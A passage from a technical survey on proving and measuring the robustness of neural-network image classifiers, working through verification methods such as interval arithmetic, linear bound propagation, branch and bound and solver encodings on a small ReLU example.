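and let a positive score mean "pedestrian". At x = 0.5 the ReLU unit outputs 0, so switching it off changes nothing. Every run gives a score of 1 and the spread is exactly zero. At x = 0.52 the full network's score is −1, and the pedestrian has disappeared. The reverse is possible too. If a unit outputs the same number for every image, switching it off at random creates a spread, although the full network's score never changes.

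Experiments on small images give mixed evidence on whether uncertainty estimates can reveal adversarial images. *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) reports that dropout networks stayed confident on adversarial images, giving their predicted class an average probability above 0.7. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) likewise found dropout overconfident. But *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* found that uncertainty was distributed differently for adversarial images than for normal and noisy ones, and *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones.

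The favourable results support using dropout to flag unusual images, though it only sometimes catches them. This is close to what Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance want at run time, and the method may serve them well there. But when dropout doesn't flag an image, that does not show that the detector would treat a slightly noisier version the same way, so the robustness claim still lacks evidence.

### Can an architecture be robust?

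The networks 1 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.5) and 1 − ReLU(x − 0.5) have the same architecture, but only the second has an output with the same sign at 0.5 and 0.52. Robustness in the strict sense is therefore a property of the trained model rather than the architecture.

An architecture can guarantee part of a network's robustness. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) proposes units that output the L∞ distance between their input and their weights, plus a bias. If no input value changes by more than ε, no unit's output does either, whatever the weights are. The radius within which an image's classification is guaranteed not to change still depends on how far the highest class score exceeds the second highest, which training determines.

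There is also a looser sense, in which some architectures tend to come out more robust than others after the same training. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) went further and claimed that a network's topology could provide robustness without adversarial training. The largest controlled comparison is by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, who gave 6,466 small architectures the same adversarial training, three times each. Under a simple attack, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 40% to 70%. (An attack searches the ball for an image that fools the network, so a better search could lower these figures.)

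Architecture clearly matters here, but the range includes designs with some connections cut, which few engineers would choose. Picking the best of 150 random designs gave an average accuracy of 47% under a stronger attack, compared with 48.2% for the best design overall. The ranking also depends on training. Wu and colleagues compared their ranking under the stronger attack with one for the same architectures after ordinary training, and found a rank correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

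For larger networks, the training recipe can affect robustness more than the architecture does. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists two versions of Swin-B, a transformer for images, that were trained with different recipes. Their accuracies under attack on ImageNet are 56.2% and 38.3%, a difference of about 18 points. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from the same source as the better Swin-B, reaches 54.5%, less than 2 points below it.

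*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gave 40 pretrained networks equal computing time for tuning and tested them on six sets of images. Each score adds up the accuracies on unaltered images, under three kinds of attack, and under common disturbances such as blur and snow, so the maximum is 30. TRADES is a training loss that also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy. These three networks had all learned from a large version of ImageNet and then a smaller one:

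| Network | Type | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Transformer | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 17.0 | 15.1 |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 7.8 | 7.5 |

The best and the worst of the three are both transformers, so the broad type of architecture predicts little. Even this comparison is not fully controlled, because their publishers used different recipes for the earlier training. The highest score overall was 19.8, for a ConvNeXt-B that learned only from the larger version. The same network scored 16.0 with classic adversarial training, and 5.8 with TRADES for 5 rounds instead of 50.

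Robustness also depends on the kind of disturbance. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that early claims for transformers often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained ones with smaller convolutional networks, and that transformers lose more accuracy than convolutional networks under changes to the phase of an image's spatial frequencies. Yet *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared networks that OpenAI had trained on the same data and found that the transformers withstood image corruptions better than the older convolutional ResNets. A parking team could cite the second result as a reason to try a transformer, but it would still have to test its own trained detector in the fog and poor light of a car park.

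## How a property of a network is proved

A verifier has to show that f(x) lies in S for every x in D without trying the inputs one by one. A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods do this. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = a₁ + a₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains its verifier, DeepPoly, with a running example that begins with the same two units. For the parking detector, the inputs would be pixel values close to those of a labelled image, and y could be the drop in a pedestrian's confidence score.

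### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

| Quantity | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| z₂ | [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| a₁ and a₂ | ReLU of [−2, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 2] + [0, 2] | [0, 4] |

This proves y ≤ 4, which is too weak. The ranges do not record that z₁ and z₂ depend on the same inputs. The value of z₁ can be 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ can be 2 only when x₂ is −1, so a₁ and a₂ cannot both be 2.

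Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied to neural networks in *AI2*. The analyst chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes, and a rule for each operation in the network. Each rule takes a shape that contains all possible inputs of the operation and returns one that contains all its possible outputs. The last shape contains everything the network can output. If it lies inside S, the property holds. If part of it lies outside S, either the network violates the property or the shape is too large, and the method does not determine which.

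More flexible shapes fit the outputs better but take longer to compute. General polyhedra can need exponentially many constraints, so DeepPoly limits each unit to one linear upper bound, one linear lower bound and a numerical range.

### Linear bounds

For z between −2 and 2, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. The two meet at z = −2 and z = 2, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU at 0. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

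y = a₁ + a₂

≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1)

= (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2

= x₁ + 2

≤ 3

This bound is tighter than 4 because x₂ cancels, but it does not prove y ≤ 2.5. Running the network on the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the true maximum is between 2 and 3.

For a unit whose input z ranges from l to u, the general rule has three cases. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is always z. Otherwise the unit is called unstable, and the verifier uses

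αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how a current verifier applies these lines to a whole network:

1. Write the property as F(x) > 0. Here F = 2.5 − y, apart from the borderline case y = 2.5.
2. Find the range [l, u] for the input of every unit, by applying the same method to the part of the network before it.
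3. Start at the output and replace each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on F, a ReLU with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line.
4. Substitute the formulas of the preceding layer, and repeat until only the inputs are left.
5. Find the smallest value of the resulting linear formula by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula smaller.

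In the example, this gives F ≥ 0.5 − x₁, and the smallest value of this bound is −0.5. That value would have to be positive to prove the property, so the result leaves open whether the property holds. The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass in training, and it works for sigmoids and many other functions, given suitable lines for them.

The second step is essential for soundness. At z = 3 the line z/2 + 1 gives 2.5, which is less than ReLU(3) = 3, so the line is a valid upper bound only within the range for which the verifier computed it. *FocusBranch* (2026) states that the bounds hold for every input that gives each unit a value within the range used for its lines.

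CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this type. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that they belong to the same framework as several older methods, some of which required the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. DeepPoly sets the slope α of the lower line to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. Newer versions of CROWN search for the values of α that give the best final bound.

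The benefit shows up if the property is y ≥ x₁, which is true for this network. With lower lines of slope α for both units,

y − x₁ ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ − x₁ = (2α − 1)x₁

Setting α = 1/2 proves the property, because the smallest value of the right-hand side is then 0. The proof fails with α = 0 or α = 1, where the smallest value is −1.

For a classifier, the verifier should bound the difference between two scores directly instead of comparing their ranges. In DeepPoly's full running example, the two scores have the ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap. Bounding the difference gives [1, 4], so the first score is always higher.

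### Splitting into cases

If the bound is too weak, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) describe branch and bound combined with adjustable linear bounds as the most effective approach at present.

One way to divide the problem is by the sign of a unit's input. Splitting on z₁ gives two cases. If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0, so y = a₂ ≤ 2, and this case is finished. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁, and the line for the second unit gives

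y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

which is no better than before. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on z₂. The three final cases are:

| Case | Output | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0 | y = ReLU(z₂) | y ≤ 2, since z₂ ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | y = z₁ | y ≤ 2, since z₁ ≤ 2 |

Every input belongs to at least one case, so y ≤ 2 everywhere, which proves y ≤ 2.5. The bound of 2 cannot be lowered because the input (1, 0) gives exactly 2.

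A network with n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, but the verifier saves work whenever it finishes a case early, as it did for z₁ ≤ 0. Fixing a unit's sign removes the gap between the ReLU and the lines that bound it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that how much the method can verify depends on choosing the units whose gaps matter most.

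There is a subtlety in using the sign of a unit as a constraint. Suppose z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, and a later layer needs an upper bound on x₁. Since x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2, it cannot exceed 0. Plain bound propagation looks only at the input box and gives x₁ ≤ 1. A method called β-CROWN, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises, adds the constraints with adjustable multipliers:

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂ for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0

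This is valid because neither z₁ nor z₂ is positive. With β₁ = β₂ = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after the adjustable slopes α and these multipliers β.

Another way to divide the problem is to cut the input box into smaller boxes. Narrower input ranges give the units narrower ranges too, so the lines fit better:

| Range of x₁ | Range of z₁ and z₂ | Linear bound | Result |
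|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | y ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 | y ≤ 1.33, finished |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | y ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3 | y ≤ 2.67, split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | y ≤ 1.2x₁ + 1.2 | y ≤ 1.8, finished |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 | y ≤ 2.4, finished |

Li and colleagues describe a common rule for choosing which input to split. The rule multiplies the size of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then picks the input with the largest product. In the bound x₁ + 2, the coefficient of x₂ is zero, so the rule picks x₁. Splitting on x₂ first would have left both halves at 2.67 and required four boxes instead of three.

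Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. For images, verifiers usually split on the signs of units. Input splitting can also fail when a property holds with no margin. It can never prove y ≤ 2 for this network, because any box that contains the corner (1, −1), however small, gives a bound slightly above 2. Splitting on signs proves the property in three cases.

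### Encodings for general solvers

An engineer can translate the whole problem into a form that an existing solver accepts, instead of writing a specialised program. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes the two usual translations.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The engineer gives it the network and the opposite of the property:

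- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- either z₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ = z₁, or z₁ ≤ 0 and a₁ = 0
- either z₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ = z₂, or z₂ ≤ 0 and a₂ = 0
- a₁ + a₂ > 2.5

The solver tries combinations of the "either–or" conditions, finds a contradiction in each, and returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the property holds. "Satisfiable" would mean that some input violates the property. Reluplex and Marabou are verifiers of this type.

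A mixed-integer solver maximises a linear expression in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here the engineer gives each ReLU a variable p that can only be 0 or 1. For the first unit, the conditions are

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2p₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − p₁)

If p₁ = 1, the constraints force a₁ = z₁ and z₁ ≥ 0. If p₁ = 0, they force a₁ = 0 and z₁ ≤ 0. The constant 2 in the constraints comes from the range of z₁, so the solver also benefits from tight interval or linear bounds. Maximising y gives exactly 2.

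Such a solver first lets p₁ take fractional values. The best choice is then p₁ = (z₁ + 2)/4, which turns the conditions into a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1. This is the same line as before, and the solver's first bound on y is again 3. The solver then splits on p₁ and p₂, which is the same as splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂.

All these methods take a trained network and a property, and in exact arithmetic all of them are sound: none reports a false property as proved. They differ in what they return and in whether they are complete for ReLU networks, meaning that they reach a decision in every case, given enough time:

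| Method | Output | Best bound in the example | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | A range for every unit | y ≤ 4 | No |
| Linear bound propagation | A linear formula that bounds the output | y ≤ 3 | No |
| Branch and bound on inputs | A bound for every small box, or a counterexample | y ≤ 2.4 after three boxes | Except for properties with no room to spare |
| Branch and bound on signs | A bound for every case, or a counterexample | y ≤ 2 | Yes, if it takes the sign constraints fully into account |
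| SMT encoding | "Unsatisfiable", or a counterexample | Proves y ≤ 2.5 directly | Yes |
| Mixed-integer encoding | The maximum and an input that reaches it | y ≤ 2 | Yes |

### What the three verdicts are worth

A verifier returns "proved", "counterexample" or "unknown", and α,β-CROWN runs its checks in an order that saves time. According to Li and colleagues, it first searches for a counterexample with an attack, which starts from many inputs and moves each in the direction that brings it closest to a violation. If the attack fails, the verifier propagates bounds once, and it starts branch and bound only if those bounds are too weak to prove the property.

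The attack needs many starting points because the search can get stuck at some of them. In the worked network, increasing x₁ from the input (0.2, 0.1), where y = 2x₁, raises y until it reaches the maximum of 2. But at (−0.5, 0) both ReLUs output 0, so small changes to the input don't affect y and the search gets stuck.

"Proved" is the strongest verdict because it covers every input in D, including those no tester would think of. The proof does not apply to inputs outside D, and Manino and colleagues warn that rounding in the actual program can invalidate it.

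A counterexample proves that the property is false, and engineers can check it without trusting the verifier by running the deployed program on that input. But it does not show how common violations are. In the worked network, y ≤ 1.9 fails for about 2.6% of the input square and y ≤ 0 fails for 75% of it, yet the verifier gives the same verdict for both.

An "unknown" result means that the method was too weak or ran out of time. It does not show that the network failed, but a safety case cannot count it as a pass. For example, linear bounds leave y ≤ 2.5 undecided even though it is true. Certified accuracy counts only images with a proof, so a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network. On one benchmark of small photographs, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) improved the verifier and raised the number of proved queries from 119 to 131, out of at most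 168 that could hold.

A verifier that returns "unknown" may still have proved something useful. The bound y ≤ 3 is proved, and it is enough if the requirement allows y to be as large as 3. If branch and bound runs out of time, the property remains proved on the boxes it has finished, so the team can direct its tests at the others. This is possible only if the verifier saves its partial results.

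### The limit on relaxing one unit at a time

Better straight lines could not have improved the bound of 3. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU on the range from −2 to 2 is a triangle with the sides

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ z/2 + 1

Take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so z₁ = z₂ = 1. The values a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 satisfy all the triangle's conditions and give y = 3, but the real network gives a₁ = a₂ = 1 for this input. A method that uses only the two triangles cannot rule out the impossible values, so it cannot prove a bound below 3.

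Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best bounds that triangles allow, for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. These bounds were only slightly better than those from a much faster method. Attacks succeeded only at radii 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the best bounds could prove safe, so the networks' robustness at the radii in between remained undecided.

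One way past the barrier is to relax a unit together with the inputs that feed it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does. Because x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1, the first unit satisfies

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

and in the same way ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2 with no splitting at all. The triangle misses this because it refers only to the sum z₁ and not to x₁ and x₂ individually.

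A second way is to relax several units jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, call their version k-ReLU, where k is the number of units in a group. For these two units it finds the constraint

2a₁ + 2a₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2

This is true because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 and |z₁| + |z₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is at most 2. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, the constraint gives y ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 units, grouping the units in pairs shrank the volume of the computed output box by a factor of almost ten million, and grouping them in threes shrank it by a further factor of about 170. The amount of computation grows quickly with group size, because the exact calculation for a group of k units combines up to 2ᵏ regions.

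The third way is to add cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real solution satisfies but some impossible ones violate. The k-ReLU constraint is an example. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced the first bound-propagation method that can use arbitrary cuts, and took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) obtains them from the verifier's own search. Suppose branch and bound has finished the case in which z₁ and z₂ are both positive. Any counterexample must then have p₁ = 0 or p₂ = 0, which gives the cut

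p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

Together with a₁ ≤ 2p₁ and a₂ ≤ 2p₂ from the mixed-integer encoding, this gives y ≤ 2 in all the remaining cases, so finishing one case has settled the others. Ordinary branch and bound does not use anything learned in one case to solve the rest.

Splitting is still needed. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that joint relaxations cannot always give exact bounds, even if they treat all the units in a layer together and do so perfectly. In their example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1), which any convex region containing the other two points must include. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint and at least 1 at every point the first layer can output. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, although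 the true minimum is 1.

Scaling up the last layer makes this error arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that span several layers, up to any fixed fraction below 100% of the network's depth. Mao and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean.

They also found that, in branch and bound, a verifier using the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case than one that relaxes units individually, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. This result doesn't measure running time, and the best relaxation itself takes very long to compute for large networks.

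### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, looked for a compromise. They compute joint constraints only for two or three units, which they select with a rule adapted from branch and bound. The reasoning is that the units most worth splitting are also those whose triangles lose the most. They added the method to Marabou and tried it on 344 robustness queries about small digit classifiers:

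| Bounds used in the first step | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 |
| Joint constraints for a few selected units | 301 |
| Joint constraints for nearly all units | 94 |

Full treatment did worst overall because it usually ran out of time, but on one of the six networks it solved all 36 queries while the selective method solved 29. Many easy queries took longer with the selective method than with DeepPoly alone, so it makes sense to try DeepPoly alone first.

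Zhou and colleagues showed that a linear bound that fails to prove a property for the whole input box can still reduce the region left to check. In the worked network, y ≤ x₁ + 2 does not prove the property for the whole box, but it does wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The verifier can discard that part and keep only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Recomputing the lines for this smaller box gives y ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without any splits.

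Their verifier clips boxes in this way after each split and also uses the sign constraints for clipping. A more thorough version uses the same constraints to tighten the ranges of individual units directly. On a benchmark of control systems, the thorough version reduced the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. On another benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long as the verifier without clipping.

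*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) shows how a verifier can reuse conflicts from earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of unit signs that cannot contain a counterexample. A conflict found for one set of inputs also holds for any subset, as long as the network and the required outputs stay the same. This could help a parking team that tests several noise levels around the same image. Retraining changes the weights, so the conflicts no longer apply.

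*FocusBranch* extends verification to disturbances that can change only a limited number of pixels, such as dead pixels in a camera. The verifier minimises its linear bounds over the actual set of permitted changes, because the permitted images do not form a box.

For control systems, Li and colleagues treat the network, the controller and the equations of motion as a single calculation and propagate bounds through it. This method can compute a box that contains every state the system can reach in the next time step, then repeat the calculation from that box. It can also prove stability. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and the verifier proves that it decreases at every step.

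Zhou and colleagues applied their verifier to stability properties of this kind for a simulated drone. On the largest problem, only the version with thorough clipping finished within the three-day limit, after about 29 hours and 1.5 billion subproblems. For the parking car, the same approach could in principle link the detector's output to the braking distance, but the team would first have to express the images, the detector and the car's motion as one calculation that the verifier can handle.

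## How architecture determines what can be proved

The same verifier can prove or disprove a property of one network in a second and run out of time on another network of the same size. Part of the difference comes from the architecture, so a team can choose one that is easier to verify.

### Verifiability needs a property, a method and a budget

Let Q be a set of queries about a network, each with a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs S. A simple measure of verifiability is

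V(Q, M, t) = the share of Q that verifier M decides within time t per query

on stated hardware. The result can change with each of the three. The 2026 verification competition, for example, included 80 queries about the stability of a drone controller. As Ladner and colleagues report, two tools settled all 80, while PyRAT and NNV found a few counterexamples and proved nothing.

A query counts as decided even if the answer is that the property doesn't hold. In a benchmark on monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, four tools decided all 50 queries and the property failed in every one, so the networks are fully verifiable in this respect even though they lack the property.

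Testability is a weaker requirement than verifiability, since engineers only have to run the network on an input and judge the output. Interpretability means that a person can follow how the network reaches its answer. A network can be verifiable without being interpretable. The best verifiers settle all the standard queries about an ACAS Xu network, although nobody can follow how its 300 units produce an answer.

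Robustness is different from verifiability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A linear classifier always allows an exact proof, but the radius of input changes it is proved to withstand may be tiny.

V depends on the weights, so the architecture alone does not determine it. To compare two architectures, a team has to train both in the same way and run the same queries on both.

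### NP-completeness and actual cases

Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that deciding properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true, where the formula consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A ReLU network can express any such formula. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give the clause above the unit

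ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

This unit outputs 1 for the single combination that breaks the clause (x₁ = x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1) and 0 for the other seven. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output, y₂, adds up

xᵢ − 2·ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)

for every variable. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1. The formula can be true exactly if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that decided all such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

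The theorem describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with size, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. One benchmark in the competition has 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Four tools settled all 100 queries, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query, because they could rule out most combinations in groups.

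A parking team therefore has to try the queries it needs rather than cite NP-completeness as a reason for having no proof. Manino and colleagues add that the worst-case difficulty depends on the number of non-linear operations in the network, which the designer controls.

### Stable and unstable units

In the worked network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, both ReLU units were unstable and the verifier needed three cases to prove y ≤ 2. Now let x₁ lie in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The sums z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both lie in [1, 4], so neither ReLU changes anything and

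y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁

which lies in [4, 6]. Linear bounds give exactly this range without any splitting. Interval arithmetic still gives only [2, 8].

The architecture and the weights are the same as before, and only the input region has changed. An architecture limits how many units can be unstable, while the weights and the region determine how many are. Suppose every input of a first-layer unit can move by ε from a central value c. The unit's sum then covers the range

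w·c + b ± ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The unit is stable if |w·c + b| is at least ε‖w‖₁. Small weights, few connections and a small ε all help.

Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in verifiability. On the new region, an engineer could replace z₁ by

2.5 + ReLU(z₁ − 2.5) − ReLU(2.5 − z₁)

which always equals z₁. The inputs of the two new units range from −1.5 to 1.5, so both units are unstable, and linear bounds now prove only y ≤ 6.75 instead of y ≤ 6. A program called ReluSplitter makes old benchmark queries harder in this spirit, by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the network's function. The two best tools in 2026 still settled all 120 queries in its benchmark, but PyRAT managed 94 and a basic tool that does no splitting managed 52.

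"Verifiability" in the parking claim is therefore more closely tied to architecture than "correctness" in the behavioural sense. Whether a detector's outputs are acceptable depends only on the function it computes, but the ability to prove that they are acceptable also depends on how the network computes that function.

### What each kind of layer adds to a proof

| Component | What the verifier has to handle |
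|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation | Nothing new, since all three are linear once training ends |
| ReLU | Two cases for each unstable unit |
| Max pooling over a 2×2 window | Up to three comparisons, each with two cases |
| Sigmoid | A curve, which splitting approximates better and better but never exactly |
| Layer normalisation | Division by a number that depends on the input |
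| Attention | Products of quantities that both vary |

Max pooling passes on the largest of several numbers. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), each comparison acts like another ReLU. Average pooling is linear, so it doesn't add any.

Batch normalisation and layer normalisation affect proofs very differently. Batch normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation stored during training, while layer normalisation computes them from the current input. Given only two numbers, layer normalisation turns (0.001, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 0.001) into (−1, 1), so a tiny change in the input reverses the output. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the jump but leaves the slope very steep.

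Attention, the operation transformers use to weigh parts of an input against each other, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The product of x and y covers a range of 40 if each lies in [9, 11], but a range of 400 if each lies in [99, 101]. Because this range grows with the size of the factors, no single Lipschitz bound can hold for all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

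Depth makes the calculated ranges looser. Suppose ten layers each rotate a pair of numbers by 45 degrees. The total rotation is one and a quarter turns, so a square of inputs centred on zero ends up as the same square. Interval arithmetic encloses the tilted square in a new upright one after every layer, and each new square is √2 times as wide as the last. After ten layers, the calculated square is 32 times as wide as the true one. Linear bounds handle rotations exactly, but they lose precision at every unstable ReLU, and the wider ranges make more units in later layers look unstable.

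Widening a network can also make it harder to verify, but does not always do so. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers in normal and wider versions with the same layers. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10, the leading verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images with the normal network and 14.33% with the wide one. For changes of up to 8/255, the shares were 1.34% and 1.32%.

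*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), an early source of design advice, recommends small networks, piecewise linear activation functions and many narrow layers rather than a few wide ones. It also notes that ACAS Xu's developers split one large network into many small ones because of hardware limits, which happened to make verification easier. The paper reports no timings, and its advice on depth came from initial experiments with one type of solver.

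### Training for stability, and pruning

A team can keep the architecture and train the weights so that fewer units are unstable. If l and u are the lower and upper limits of a unit's sum, the training loss can include the penalty

max(0, −l·u)

which is positive only when l is negative and u is positive. On the original square, each unit of the worked network has l = −2 and u = 2 and adds 4 to the loss. On the region with x₁ in [2, 3], each adds nothing.

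If every unit is stable on a region D, the network can compute only a linear function plus a constant there. This hardly matters when D is a small ball around one image, because each ball can have its own linear function. It would severely limit a controller if D were its entire operating range, because one such function would have to cover every situation.

Pruning addresses the same problem by removing parts of the network. Removing a ReLU unit halves the maximum number of cases, and removing individual weights reduces ‖w‖₁, which makes the remaining units more stable. Kuper and colleagues suggested that pruned networks might be easier to verify, since other researchers had compressed networks heavily without losing accuracy. But the pruned network is a different function, so its developers have to repeat their tests.

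### Monotone networks

For some components, engineers know which way the output should move when an input changes. For example, a braking controller should never brake less because a pedestrian is closer. If all of a network's weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, the architecture guarantees monotonicity, meaning that a larger input never leads to a smaller output.

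Such a network also makes other proofs trivial. On any box of inputs, its output is smallest when every input is at its lower limit and largest when every input is at its upper limit, so two runs give the exact output range, however deep the network is.

The restriction is severe because a network with ReLU as its only activation function can then compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It cannot compute min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off. Adding units that compute min(z, 0) solves this particular problem. But monotonicity is the wrong property for a pedestrian detector, because brightening a pixel can reveal a dark coat or hide a white one.

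### 1-Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's outputs can change as its inputs change. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the whole network, so if every layer has a bound of at most 1, the network does too. Researchers call such networks 1-Lipschitz.

One way to build such a layer is to calculate its weights from a free parameter by a formula that can only produce safe values. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, let training choose any number a and use weights with the rows

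(1 − a², −2a)/(1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²)/(1 + a²)

With a = 0.5, the rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Every a gives a rotation, and rotations preserve distances, so the architecture guarantees the bound whatever value of a training produces. Some other methods add a penalty to the loss, which keeps the weights close to values that satisfy the bound but doesn't guarantee that they satisfy it. Others change the training algorithm so that each step starts and ends with weights that satisfy the bound.

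The reward is a robustness certificate after a single run, calculated from the lead m of the highest score over the next. If L limits how far the whole list of scores can move in L2 distance, and not just each score, the guaranteed radius rises from m/(2L) to

m / (L√2)

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. In ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the winning class led by 10.2, but a change to the image of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. The 1-Lipschitz network's answer was guaranteed to hold for any change up to about 0.24. A large lead is therefore little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known.

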